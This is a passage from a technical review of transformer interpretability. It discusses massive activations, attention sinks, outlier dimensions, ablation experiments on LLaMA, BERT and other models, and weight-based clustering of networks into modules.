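$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{i:\; g_{ic}>0} g_{ic}\,u_{ic}\,w_i$$

where $g_{ic}$ and $u_{ic}$ are the weights with which neuron $i$ reads the coordinate. Neurons with a negative gate weight drop out because SiLU shuts them off.

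In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the relevant coordinate is 894. In one random five-token sequence, its value at the first token was 8.8 after normalization, while every other coordinate of that token was below 2 in absolute value. The MLP's largest outputs were near 400. To see which neurons could be responsible, Mao and colleagues calculated each neuron's coefficient in the sum, $g_{ic}u_{ic}\|w_i\|$. Neuron 1417 accounted for 0.9998 of the sum of squared coefficients, so the output pattern is almost exactly that neuron's write vector, which is one column of the down-projection matrix. In the other five models, two or three neurons with similar write vectors produced the pattern together.

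They also fed the MLP random vectors. The output had massive activations when they moved a vector's largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. This is good evidence that a large value at coordinate 894 is sufficient to produce massive activations.

It does not seem to be necessary. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token and measured the average share of the next layer's attention that went to that token. The share was normally 0.89 and stayed there for every value above about −2.5, a range that includes the other tokens' values in the five-token sequence (−0.8 to 1.0). Only when they made the coordinate strongly negative did the share fall to about 0.46 and the massive activations disappear. The first token's other coordinates therefore probably help to activate the neuron.

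These results fit a trigger direction in which coordinate 894 has the largest weight, but they don't fit a purely quadratic form. A square is the same for $s_\star^\top h$ and $-s_\star^\top h$, so a strongly negative value should have brought the massive activation back. The activation was absent even at −25, as we would expect if SiLU had shut off the neuron's gate.

### What normalization does to the extreme vector

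Each later layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, which changes the effect of the massive activation. Take a vector with 4,096 coordinates, two of them equal to 1,000 and the rest close to 1 in size. Its length is

$$\sqrt{2\times1000^2 + 4094\times1^2} \approx 1416$$

RMSNorm multiplies the vector by $\sqrt{4096}/1416 \approx 0.045$, so the two extreme values become about 45 and the others about 0.045. The extreme coordinates hold 99.8 percent of the squared length, so little remains of what distinguished this token from others. If another token has the same two extremes but unrelated values in its other coordinates, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.998.

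Real models come close to this. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations had varied vectors before the MLP that writes those activations and nearly identical vectors afterwards. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, the direction of the first token's vector hardly changed across inputs or across the layers after layer 7.

Almost every later head therefore receives the same input at that token, apart from the learned gains of its layer. In Llama 2 7B, this applies to the heads in layers 3 to 31, or 928 of the 1,024 heads. If the two extreme coordinates are $a$ and $b$, a head's key for the token is approximately

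$$k \approx 45\,(r_a + r_b)$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rows of the head's key matrix for those coordinates. In the example, if all the rows are equally long and point in random directions, these two contribute about 22 times as much to the key as the other 4,094 rows combined. The value vector is also nearly constant, for the same reason.

A massive activation can thus connect hundreds of heads to one or two neurons. As with outlier dimensions, a graph built from weights shows nothing unusual if these coordinates get only an average share of the heads' weight. A graph built from activations would reveal the connection more easily.

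Such an edge also differs from the edges we want within a module. Its signal is almost the same in every text, so it gives the head little information about what the earlier layers have computed. Sun and colleagues compare the signal to an extra set of parameters.

### Do massive activations cause attention sinks?

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention of many heads regardless of its meaning. It is often the same token that has the massive activation. A head's attention weights over all available tokens must add up to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. A token with a constant key can receive it. In a text of 100 tokens, if one token's score is 5 higher than the equal scores of the other 99, that token receives 60 percent of the attention.

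Not every head uses the constant key in this way. According to Sun and colleagues, a head has a sink if its queries generally lie closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, and attention depends more on content.

Shi and colleagues argue that sinks result from massive activations and not from the softmax, the function that makes attention weights add up to one. In Qwen3-4B, sinks appear in the layers that follow the massive activation. Masking some coordinates of the first token's vector before each of these layers made that token's sink less dominant.

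This evidence doesn't establish the claim. The masking only weakened the sink, and a sink was already visible in layer 7, where attention runs before the MLP that writes the massive activation. Shi and colleagues attribute this earlier sink to a stable direction already present in the stream. That may be right, but it means a sink can exist before the extreme values do. Mao and colleagues' overwriting experiment is stronger evidence that the massive activation supports much of the sink in a trained model. The remaining share of 0.46 is hard to interpret, because even uniform attention would give the first token a large share in a short text.

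Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, to test whether massive activations and attention sinks can be separated. They counted an attention head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30 percent of its attention to one position in the first half of a 64-token text.

| Training setup | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
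|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with RMSNorm before each step | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Another RMSNorm after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

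Changing the normalization reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 42, but sinks remained common. Training only on predictions with a long context produced activations ten times as large and far fewer sinks.

The second row is less convincing than it looks because, if the other coordinates were close to 1, a single value of 520 would still account for more than 98 percent of a vector's squared length. That is enough to make the normalized vector nearly constant. DynamicTanh is a cleaner test because it squashes each coordinate separately, so a large value cannot shrink the others. It also left the most sinks of any setup in the table.

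The results with gated heads suggest that sinks absorb unwanted attention, because both sinks and massive activations mostly disappear when a head can turn down its own output. This undermines Shi and colleagues' argument that the softmax is not the cause. A narrower version of their claim still holds, that models with standard normalization come to rely on massive activations for their sinks, although models trained differently form sinks in another way.

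During training, attention sinks may also cause massive activations, rather than the reverse. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes an account of this by Chen, Lin and Yao. A token that many later positions attend to accumulates gradients from all of them. The derivative of the normalization step shrinks as the token's vector grows, so a massive activation would limit these gradients. When Chen and colleagues reduced the gradient through the value vectors by other means, massive activations shrank but sinks persisted.

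McClendon and colleagues confirmed that the gradient at the sink token is inversely proportional to the size of the token's vector. This largely follows from the normalization formula, so the result shows that a massive activation dampens gradients, but not that training produces massive activations for that purpose.

### Models that mix two kinds of attention

Some recent models use ordinary attention in only a fraction of their layers. The other layers use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines where massive activations appear in these hybrid models.

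In models that mix linear and ordinary attention, massive activations appear right before the ordinary attention layers. Su and colleagues tracked the main sink token through 500 texts in models where one layer in every twelve uses ordinary attention. In at least 99.4 percent of cases, the token's largest value within a run of linear attention layers occurred in the last layer of the run. When they trained small models with a single ordinary attention layer at different depths, the peak moved with that layer. This is strong evidence that the position of the ordinary attention layer determines where the peak forms.

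They then measured how much of the peak remained in the linear-attention layers between two ordinary attention layers, as a share of the smaller neighbouring peak. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model using Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, the figure was 18 percent with one ordinary layer in twelve, 27 percent with one in six and 78 percent with one in three. As ordinary attention becomes more common, the separate peaks merge into the long plateau seen in a standard transformer.

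In one case they traced a single coordinate through the whole cycle. Layer 11 wrote the extreme value, the token became a sink in layer 12's attention, and layer 12 then cancelled most of the value. Standard transformers seem to delay this cancellation until close to the final layer. Su and colleagues found similar peaks and plateaus in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters. Adding output gates to the ordinary attention layers greatly weakened the peaks, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but small ones remained.

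In hybrids with little ordinary attention, a massive activation may persist across only a few neighbouring layers. A search for its source should cover the layers before each ordinary attention layer, since several of them may write and cancel extreme values.

### How the extremes develop during training

McClendon and colleagues tracked the largest coordinates of the sink token through training in their own small models and in the public Pythia models. As with BERT's outlier dimensions, chance largely determined which coordinates became extreme. Three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds shared none of their top three coordinates. In the version they followed most closely, the final top three were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

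Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three coordinates' share of the token's squared length then rose from 55 to 99 percent. The mid-sized coordinates gradually shrank, but the share rose mainly because the top three grew, gaining about 2.9 times as much as the others lost. A massive activation can therefore involve many more coordinates in a partly trained model than in the finished one. The top three also partly compensate for one another, since removing one reduced attention to the sink by much less than a third of the reduction from removing all three.

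Weight decay limits how large the extremes become. Let $w$ be the weights that write to an extreme coordinate, $\tilde g$ the gradient after Adam has rescaled it, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Each step changes $w$ by $-\eta(\tilde g + \lambda w)$, so to a good approximation

$$\frac{d\|w\|^2}{dt} = 2\eta\,\|w\|^2(\tilde G - \lambda), \qquad \tilde G = -\frac{\langle w, \tilde g\rangle}{\|w\|^2}$$

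The weights grow as long as $\tilde G$ exceeds $\lambda$. If the activation $m$ is proportional to $\|w\|$ and the push from the gradient is proportional to $1/m$, then $\tilde G$ is proportional to $1/m^2$. The peak activation is then proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so quadrupling the weight decay would halve it.

The measured exponent was −0.51, close to the predicted −0.5. McClendon and colleagues chose the $1/m$ rule to match the measured exponent, so this agreement is not an independent test. However, the rule also implies that $\|w\|$ should grow as the square root of training time before the peak, and they observed this too. Sun and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this account. Without weight decay, their largest activation reached 12,275 instead of 3,818.

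In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient's push on the large coordinates was about a hundred times too weak to counteract the decay, but Adam's rescaling made it strong enough. This adds to the evidence from the previous section that Adam is responsible for extreme coordinates. The rescaling does not explain why some large coordinates survive and others collapse, because the push was similar for both.

The later decline is harder to explain. In a 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation shrank after its peak even though the norm of the weights writing to it rose from 10.8 to 11.5. The activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues could not identify why. Large weights can therefore show where a massive activation comes from, but we have to run the model to measure its size.

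## What the model loses when dominant directions are deleted

A direction can dominate a matrix or connect hundreds of heads without being necessary to the model. To find out whether it is necessary, researchers delete it in a running model and measure how much worse the predictions become. They should do this before subtracting the direction from a graph of the weights, because the result determines how to interpret the subtraction. If the model works equally well without the direction, we can treat it as a by-product of training. If the model breaks, we can still subtract the direction to see the weaker connections, but we can't call it noise, and any groups we then find describe only part of the computation.

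### Three ways to delete a direction

Suppose a coordinate of the residual stream has the value $x = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is its average over many texts and $\varepsilon$ is the deviation for the current one. Setting the coordinate to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with its mean removes only $\varepsilon$. If zeroing damages the model and mean replacement does not, the model depends on the constant $\mu$ but not on the information in $\varepsilon$. The coordinate then works like a bias, a fixed number that a layer adds regardless of its input.

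Researchers can also remove a singular component from a weight matrix. This changes the matrix's output by

$$\Delta y = -\sigma_k\, u_k\,(v_k^\top x)$$

so the size of the change depends on how far each input points along $v_k$. Like zeroing, it removes both a constant and a varying part. One could restore the constant by adding $\sigma_k u_k (v_k^\top \bar x)$ to the output, where $\bar x$ is the average input. The main spectral experiments below do not do this, so they can't distinguish a model that needs a constant from one that needs a varying signal.

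### Massive activations behave like constants

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* compares setting massive activations to zero with replacing them with their means in two Llama models. The researchers changed the activations only at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run normally. They changed at most four numbers per text in the 7B model and two in the 13B model, and calculated the means from 100 other texts. The table gives accuracies averaged over five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

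| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | Set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations did no harm, but this is a weak control because a median activation in the 7B model is about 0.2, while the largest massive activation is above 2,500. The comparison with mean replacement is much more informative because it involves the same coordinates at the same tokens.

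The massive activations vary little between texts. In the 7B model, the two largest average 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, or 5.5 percent of the average in each case. In the 13B model, the variation is about 1 percent. A deviation of 141 is still far larger than an ordinary activation, but the extreme values at a token tend to rise and fall together, and normalization cancels a change in their common scale. Later layers therefore receive almost the same input when the mean replaces the true value.

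The constant seems to act mainly through attention. The output of a head at position $k$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, which the paper splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i \le k} p_{ki}\, v_i = \sum_{i \in C} p_{ki}\, v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_{ki}\, v_i$$

Here $p_{ki}$ is the attention that position $k$ gives to position $i$, and $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first part was nearly the same vector at every position, and it was similar for different texts.

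If models develop massive activations because they need such a constant, a model that is given one directly should not develop them. The researchers tested this by training a small GPT-2 model in which every attention head had an extra key vector and value vector, both learned and independent of the text. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations. Adding an ordinary extra token at the start of each text did not eliminate them.

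Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing and mean replacement tests on many more models. They report that the additional key and value vectors do not work in every architecture, and that some models perform almost as well without their massive activations. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, with the usual start-of-text token included.

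| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Mean replacement was harmless in all of these models, which suggests that massive activations generally carry little information about the text. But models differ greatly in how much they depend on the constant, even within the Gemma 2 family. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break without it. Performance tended to fall more in models where the values jump up early, stay level and drop near the end, but there were exceptions.

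Results are harder to interpret when deletion does little damage than when it does a lot. Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations only where they first appeared. Falcon-2-11B's perplexity rose only from 4.91 to 5.28, but its largest activation grows in several steps, so later layers may have rebuilt much of it. Showing that such a model doesn't need its massive activations would require removing them after every layer that writes them.

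### Zeroing also rescales everything else

A massive activation accounts for most of the length of its token's vector, so zeroing it changes how the next normalization step scales every other coordinate. In the earlier example, where two coordinates were 1,000 and the other 4,094 were close to 1, zeroing the two large coordinates shortens the vector from about 1,416 to 64. After RMSNorm, each of the other coordinates is about 22 times as large as it would be without the zeroing.

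The collapse after zeroing could therefore have two causes. Later heads may depend on the constant key and value that the extreme coordinates produce, or they may fail when the token's other contents, which the massive activation had kept small, become larger. Only a few tokens change scale in this way, but many heads attend to them from every later position, so the effect could spread through the whole text.

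Mean replacement avoids the problem because it barely changes the vector's length. However, it tests whether the model needs the variation, so it can't show which of the two causes explains the damage from zeroing. A better control for that purpose would zero the extreme coordinates but still divide by the original length, so that the ordinary coordinates keep their usual scale. Another would move the extreme values to two different coordinates, which preserves the length but changes the keys and values that the heads compute.

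Deleting a few random coordinates for comparison doesn't separate the effect of rescaling from that of lost information, because removing an ordinary coordinate hardly changes a vector's length. Much of the evidence on outlier dimensions has the same weakness. The model depends on the deleted value in either case, but if the damage comes from rescaling, the value serves more to set the scale of other values than to carry information between units.

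### Outlier dimensions in BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues deleted outlier dimensions from BERT and related models by setting their gains and biases to zero in the final normalization step of each layer. In a model with 12 layers, this means zeroing 24 parameters per dimension.

BERT-base and RoBERTa are trained to fill in hidden words. Deleting both outlier dimensions raised the loss on this task from 2.30 to 4.53 in BERT-base and from 1.99 to 7.85 in RoBERTa. Deleting two random dimensions instead raised the loss by only 0.01 in each model. Without its outlier dimensions, RoBERTa also replaced many words it could already see, often with nonsense.

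The damage from deleting a dimension depended on the task, so a dimension that looks unimportant on one benchmark may be essential on another. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on a set of language tasks and found that dimension 308 mattered most for rating how similar two sentences are. Deleting it lowered the score on that task by 23.4 points, but lowered the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical by only 2.2 points. Deleting dimension 381 lowered those scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points, respectively.

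When Kovaleva and colleagues deleted both dimensions before fine-tuning, BERT lost no more than 2.9 points on any task. A few epochs of training were enough for other weights to compensate. So BERT can learn the tasks without these coordinates, even though the trained model relies on them.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the deletion with five fine-tuning runs. Deleting dimensions 308 and 381 from BERT lowered its average accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5 to 58.4 percent. Deleting random pairs had no effect. For the rest of the paper, they counted a dimension as an outlier only if deleting it did at least five times as much damage on MNLI as deleting a random one. This definition partly guarantees that deleting outliers does harm, although the earlier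 work had already identified the two BERT dimensions.

Puccetti and colleagues found that the values in these dimensions track how common a token was in BERT's training data. So unlike most massive activations, these dimensions carry information about the current token. Zeroing them removes both that information and their average value, so it can't show whether BERT needs the information or only the average. The pattern across layers doesn't resolve this either. Dimension 381 correlated most with frequency in layers 4 to 6, where deleting it also did the most harm. But dimension 308 correlated most with frequency in the early layers, while deleting it hurt word prediction most in layers near the end.

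To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. The first model's training text had a separator token after every sentence. The second model's text had one only after every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. For the third model, they kept the frequent separators but randomly replaced many common words with rare ones.

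| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common words often replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The last row supports a role for word frequency, since flattening the frequencies left no outlier whose deletion severely damaged the model. But the random replacements also corrupted the text, and each condition had only one training run. The separator result is harder to interpret, because making the most common token rarer increased the damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one, while the first model had two.

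### Outlier dimensions that favor common words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) give a more specific account of what outlier dimensions do in models that predict the next word. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, they studied the last layer of eight such models. (Earlier sections cited this work as *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*.) They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly, with and without its last-layer outlier dimensions.

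| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
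| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |

In the first five models, deleting the outlier dimensions made predictions less accurate and more varied. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the outlier dimensions, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the", and was still right 4.7 percent of the time. Favoring common words is a sensible default because "the" and "a" alone account for 7.5 percent of the correct answers.

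The last step of the model explains how this works. The unembedding matrix $U$ has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the score of token $t$ is the product of its row with the last-layer vector $x$. We can split this score into the contribution of the outlier dimensions $O$ and that of all the others:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k \in O} U_{tk}\, x_k + \sum_{k \notin O} U_{tk}\, x_k$$

In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of common words such as "the", roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. Adding 5 to a word's score multiplies its probability relative to other words by $e^5$, or about 150.

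This boost remains even when a common word would be wrong. In passages where Pythia predicts "States", the outlier dimensions boost "the" by about the same amount as elsewhere, but the other dimensions boost "States" by more. The outlier dimensions therefore act like a fixed list of word frequencies, which the rest of the model has to override. We expect that replacing these dimensions with their means would do much less harm than zeroing them, as it does for massive activations, but Macocco and colleagues did not report that test in their main results.

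Rescaling is less of a concern here. Macocco and colleagues multiply the last-layer values directly by the unembedding matrix, which suggests they took those values after the final normalization. If so, the deletion doesn't disturb any later normalization step.

The preference for common words develops before the outlier dimensions do. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension but already overused words such as "the" and "and". Most of the outlier dimensions appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000, and by step 16,000 deleting them lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Like fine-tuned BERT, the model could implement the same function in more than one way.

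The remaining three models do not fit this account. In OPT and Gemma, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the scores nearly cancel out, and removing these dimensions has little effect. StableLM loses a lot of accuracy without them, but its predictions become less varied rather than more varied. BERT also seems to differ, since Puccetti and colleagues found that it predicted common words more often after they removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues point out that BERT has a different architecture and that the two groups selected their dimensions differently.

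Most of these results count against Timkey and van Schijndel's conclusion that model behavior does not rely on the coordinates that dominate similarity. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time, while Macocco and colleagues zeroed up to 38 together, and removing a group of coordinates can harm the model even if removing any one of them does little harm.

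In OPT and Gemma, however, a coordinate can have extreme values but little effect on predictions. The model multiplies a coordinate's value by weights when computing the output, so a huge value can have little effect if those weights are small or the resulting contributions cancel.

### Deleting parts of the spectrum

The strongest singular components of a weight matrix are also important in the models tested so far. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410M by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity.

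Removing the largest tenth did substantial damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing tenths further down the spectrum did progressively less damage. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

Removing the largest tenth always removes the most squared size, so the damage isn't surprising by itself. Staats and colleagues did not compare this removal with a random change of the same size in the language models. Size can't explain the result for the smallest tenth, though, because removing it takes away less than removing any other group, so those components must matter for some reason other than their gain.

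One possible reason is that they receive large inputs. Averaged over inputs, the squared change in the output after deleting component $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta y\|^2 = \sigma_k^2\; v_k^\top\, \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]\, v_k$$

The singular values of a matrix show how much it amplifies a signal in each direction, but the strength of the output when the model runs also depends on the input. A component with a gain of 0.5 contributes 25 to the mean squared output if the mean squared input along its direction is 100, while a component with a gain of 2 contributes only 4 if its mean squared input is 1.

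The overlaps that Staats and colleagues measured between singular vectors and the main directions of the activations fit this explanation. In Pythia's MLP matrices, the overlaps were high at both ends of the spectrum, where deletion did the most harm. These high overlaps show that the weights line up with the data, but not that the small components receive large inputs, because the activation direction closest to a singular vector can have a small variance. In one layer tracked through training, the large components had lined up with the activations after only 1,000 steps, while the small ones did so much later.

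Staats and colleagues also argue that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions did not clearly change its accuracy, but deleting the same tenth after fine-tuning caused a sharp drop. However, when the deletion came first, the model could adapt to it during fine-tuning, just as BERT did after losing its outlier dimensions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that what the model learns in fine-tuning is stored in the small components, and in the Pythia experiment some small components mattered without any fine-tuning.

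### Controls for the size of the deletion

In a 2026 preprint with more careful controls, Shihab and colleagues deleted the strongest 1 percent of singular directions, which they call the upper tail of the spectrum, in selected layers of four models. For a head with 128 directions, that means two per matrix. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and how much its perplexity rose on ordinary text.

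| Matrices changed | Points lost on GSM8K | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 25.1 | 0.10 |
| Value and output | 14.7 | 0.08 |
| MLP | 17.2 | 0.14 |
| All of these | 32.4 | 0.22 |
| Random control | 2.6 | 0.05 |

Deleting the dominant directions barely changed perplexity but substantially lowered scores on four reasoning benchmarks. Deleting the query and key directions also lowered accuracy at tracking who or what a long text refers to, from 73.6 to 61.8 percent, but did much less harm to instruction following.

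Shihab and colleagues scaled up the remaining components to restore the matrices' original size, to check that the damage did not come simply from shrinking them. The median scaling factor was 1.24, which implies that the deleted directions held about 35 percent of the squared size. The rescaled model lost 25.9 points, almost the same as without rescaling. Removing random directions with the same total squared size did much less harm.

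Another control addresses the normalization problem more directly. Shihab and colleagues changed the weights outside the strongest directions, adjusting the strength of the change until the typical size of the activations and the variance of the attention scores were close to those after the deletion, with median mismatches of 1.8 and 2.6 percent. This model kept most of its reasoning ability, so a change in overall scale can't by itself explain the damage from the deletion. The control does not keep each token's normalization fixed, but it makes rescaling a much less likely explanation here than for massive activations.

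The strongest directions of a head's query-key product do not necessarily come from the strongest directions of each matrix. Shihab and colleagues therefore targeted the product directly with another change to the two matrices, under the same limits on rank and size. In Llama, the share of the change that fell on the intended directions rose from 52 to 79 percent. The average score on the five reasoning benchmarks fell to 32.4, compared with 35.1 after the ordinary deletion, 54.8 after a random one and 57.9 in the intact model. The better-targeted deletion did more harm, which is further evidence that these directions matter.

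This evidence comes from one preprint, and the researchers chose layers with especially strong leading directions. They also deleted each head's own strongest directions, so we can't tell from the results how much of the damage comes from directions that many heads share.

### Squared size and function can come apart

Phi-4's massive activations account for a large part of the residual stream's size at certain tokens, yet zeroing them where they first appear barely affects the model. A model can also fail even when we keep most of the squared size of its weights. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, found this in transformers with at most 2.2 million parameters that had learned three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97 using a single shared body.

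For each matrix in the shared body, Xu computed how the weights had changed since initialization and kept only the strongest singular components of that change. Fifty components held about 88 percent of the change's squared size, but accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 percent. Accuracy began to recover only with 80 to 100 components. With 64, it ranged from 3 to 87 percent depending on the model and the weight decay, although the paper's introduction gives an average of about 1 percent.

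Xu concludes that the weaker components contain essential information. That may be true, but losing 12 percent of the squared size produces an error about 35 percent as long as the original change ($\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$), and the error affects every matrix at once. A random error of the same size might also have destroyed the models' accuracy. The result does show that the retained components can hold a high share of the squared size and still not be enough for the model to work.

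Xu found a far more compact description of the same weights by treating all of a model's weights as one long vector and recording its path through training. Keeping only the five main directions of that path brought accuracy to between 93 and 99 percent. A singular value decomposition of one matrix at a time can't find these directions because each one changes many matrices together.

These directions did not correspond to separate tasks, since removing any one of the most important ones broke all three. But Xu separated the tasks with a different method, which finds the weight changes that most affect each task's loss. Removing ten such directions for addition lowered addition accuracy by 10 to 35 points and left the other two tasks within 1 percent of their original accuracy. The models had largely separate mechanisms for the three tasks, even though every major matrix contributed to all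 of them. Examining the singular components of individual matrices would not have revealed these mechanisms.

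## Building the coupling graph of a trained transformer

Searching for modules requires a graph whose nodes are the units and a rule for how strongly to connect them. Researchers first tried this on small image classifiers, where the rule is simple because each weight connects one neuron to one neuron in the next layer.

### Clustering small networks by their weights

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and its successor by Filan and colleagues used the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge. Each network in the 2020 paper had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers pruned (deleted) 90 percent of its weights late in training, because pressure to save connections may favor modules in biology. They then used spectral clustering to split the network into four groups. As a baseline, they shuffled the entries of each layer's weight matrix 320 times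 and clustered every shuffled network the same way.

| Images | Dropout | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
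| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the networks more clusterable on all three datasets, but the groups were far from separate. If we pick a group at random and then pick one of its edges in proportion to weight, the chance that the edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. For MNIST with dropout, this chance is 46 percent, compared with 51 percent after shuffling.

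The groups seem to come from learning and not just from running the training algorithm. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels learned nothing, and none had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. With only 3,000 random images, the networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and each of the ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles.

Filan and colleagues extended the method to twelve groups and larger networks. Six public models trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, were all more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Medium-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 generally were not unless training combined dropout with pruning.

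They also trained small networks with a penalty meant to make them clusterable. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but it lowered the shuffled networks' average even more, from 10.04 to 8.14. The penalty had mostly changed the values of the weights rather than their arrangement, so the drop in n-cut alone would have been misleading. With pruning, the penalized networks had a lower average n-cut than their shuffled versions, but test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent.

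### Testing whether the groups have a function

A low n-cut does not show that a group of neurons has a specific function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore compared each group with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. They measured how much accuracy the network lost without the group, and generated an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. Neurons that respond together to one image probably detect related features.

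More groups were unusually important than we would expect by chance, but a typical group was not always more important than a random set. Removing a typical group did about 1.5 times as much damage as removing a random set in VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, but only about half as much in a similar network trained on CIFAR-10. Many groups responded strongly to a single image, but they rarely specialized in one class of object.

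Hod and colleagues also built graphs from correlations between the neurons' activations. The groups found this way were about as important and coherent as those found from the weights. In these image classifiers, the weights alone were enough to find some groups with a function.

### Shuffling destroys hubs as well as modules

Shuffling every entry of a weight matrix is a poor null model when some rows and columns are much stronger than others. It breaks up modules, but it also removes hubs by spreading the weights of strongly connected neurons over the whole layer.

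Suppose four neurons feed four others, and one neuron on each side has connections three times as strong as the rest. The weights are on the left, and one way of shuffling them is on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}9&3&3&3\\3&1&1&1\\3&1&1&1\\3&1&1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}9&1&1&1\\1&3&3&1\\1&3&1&3\\1&1&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

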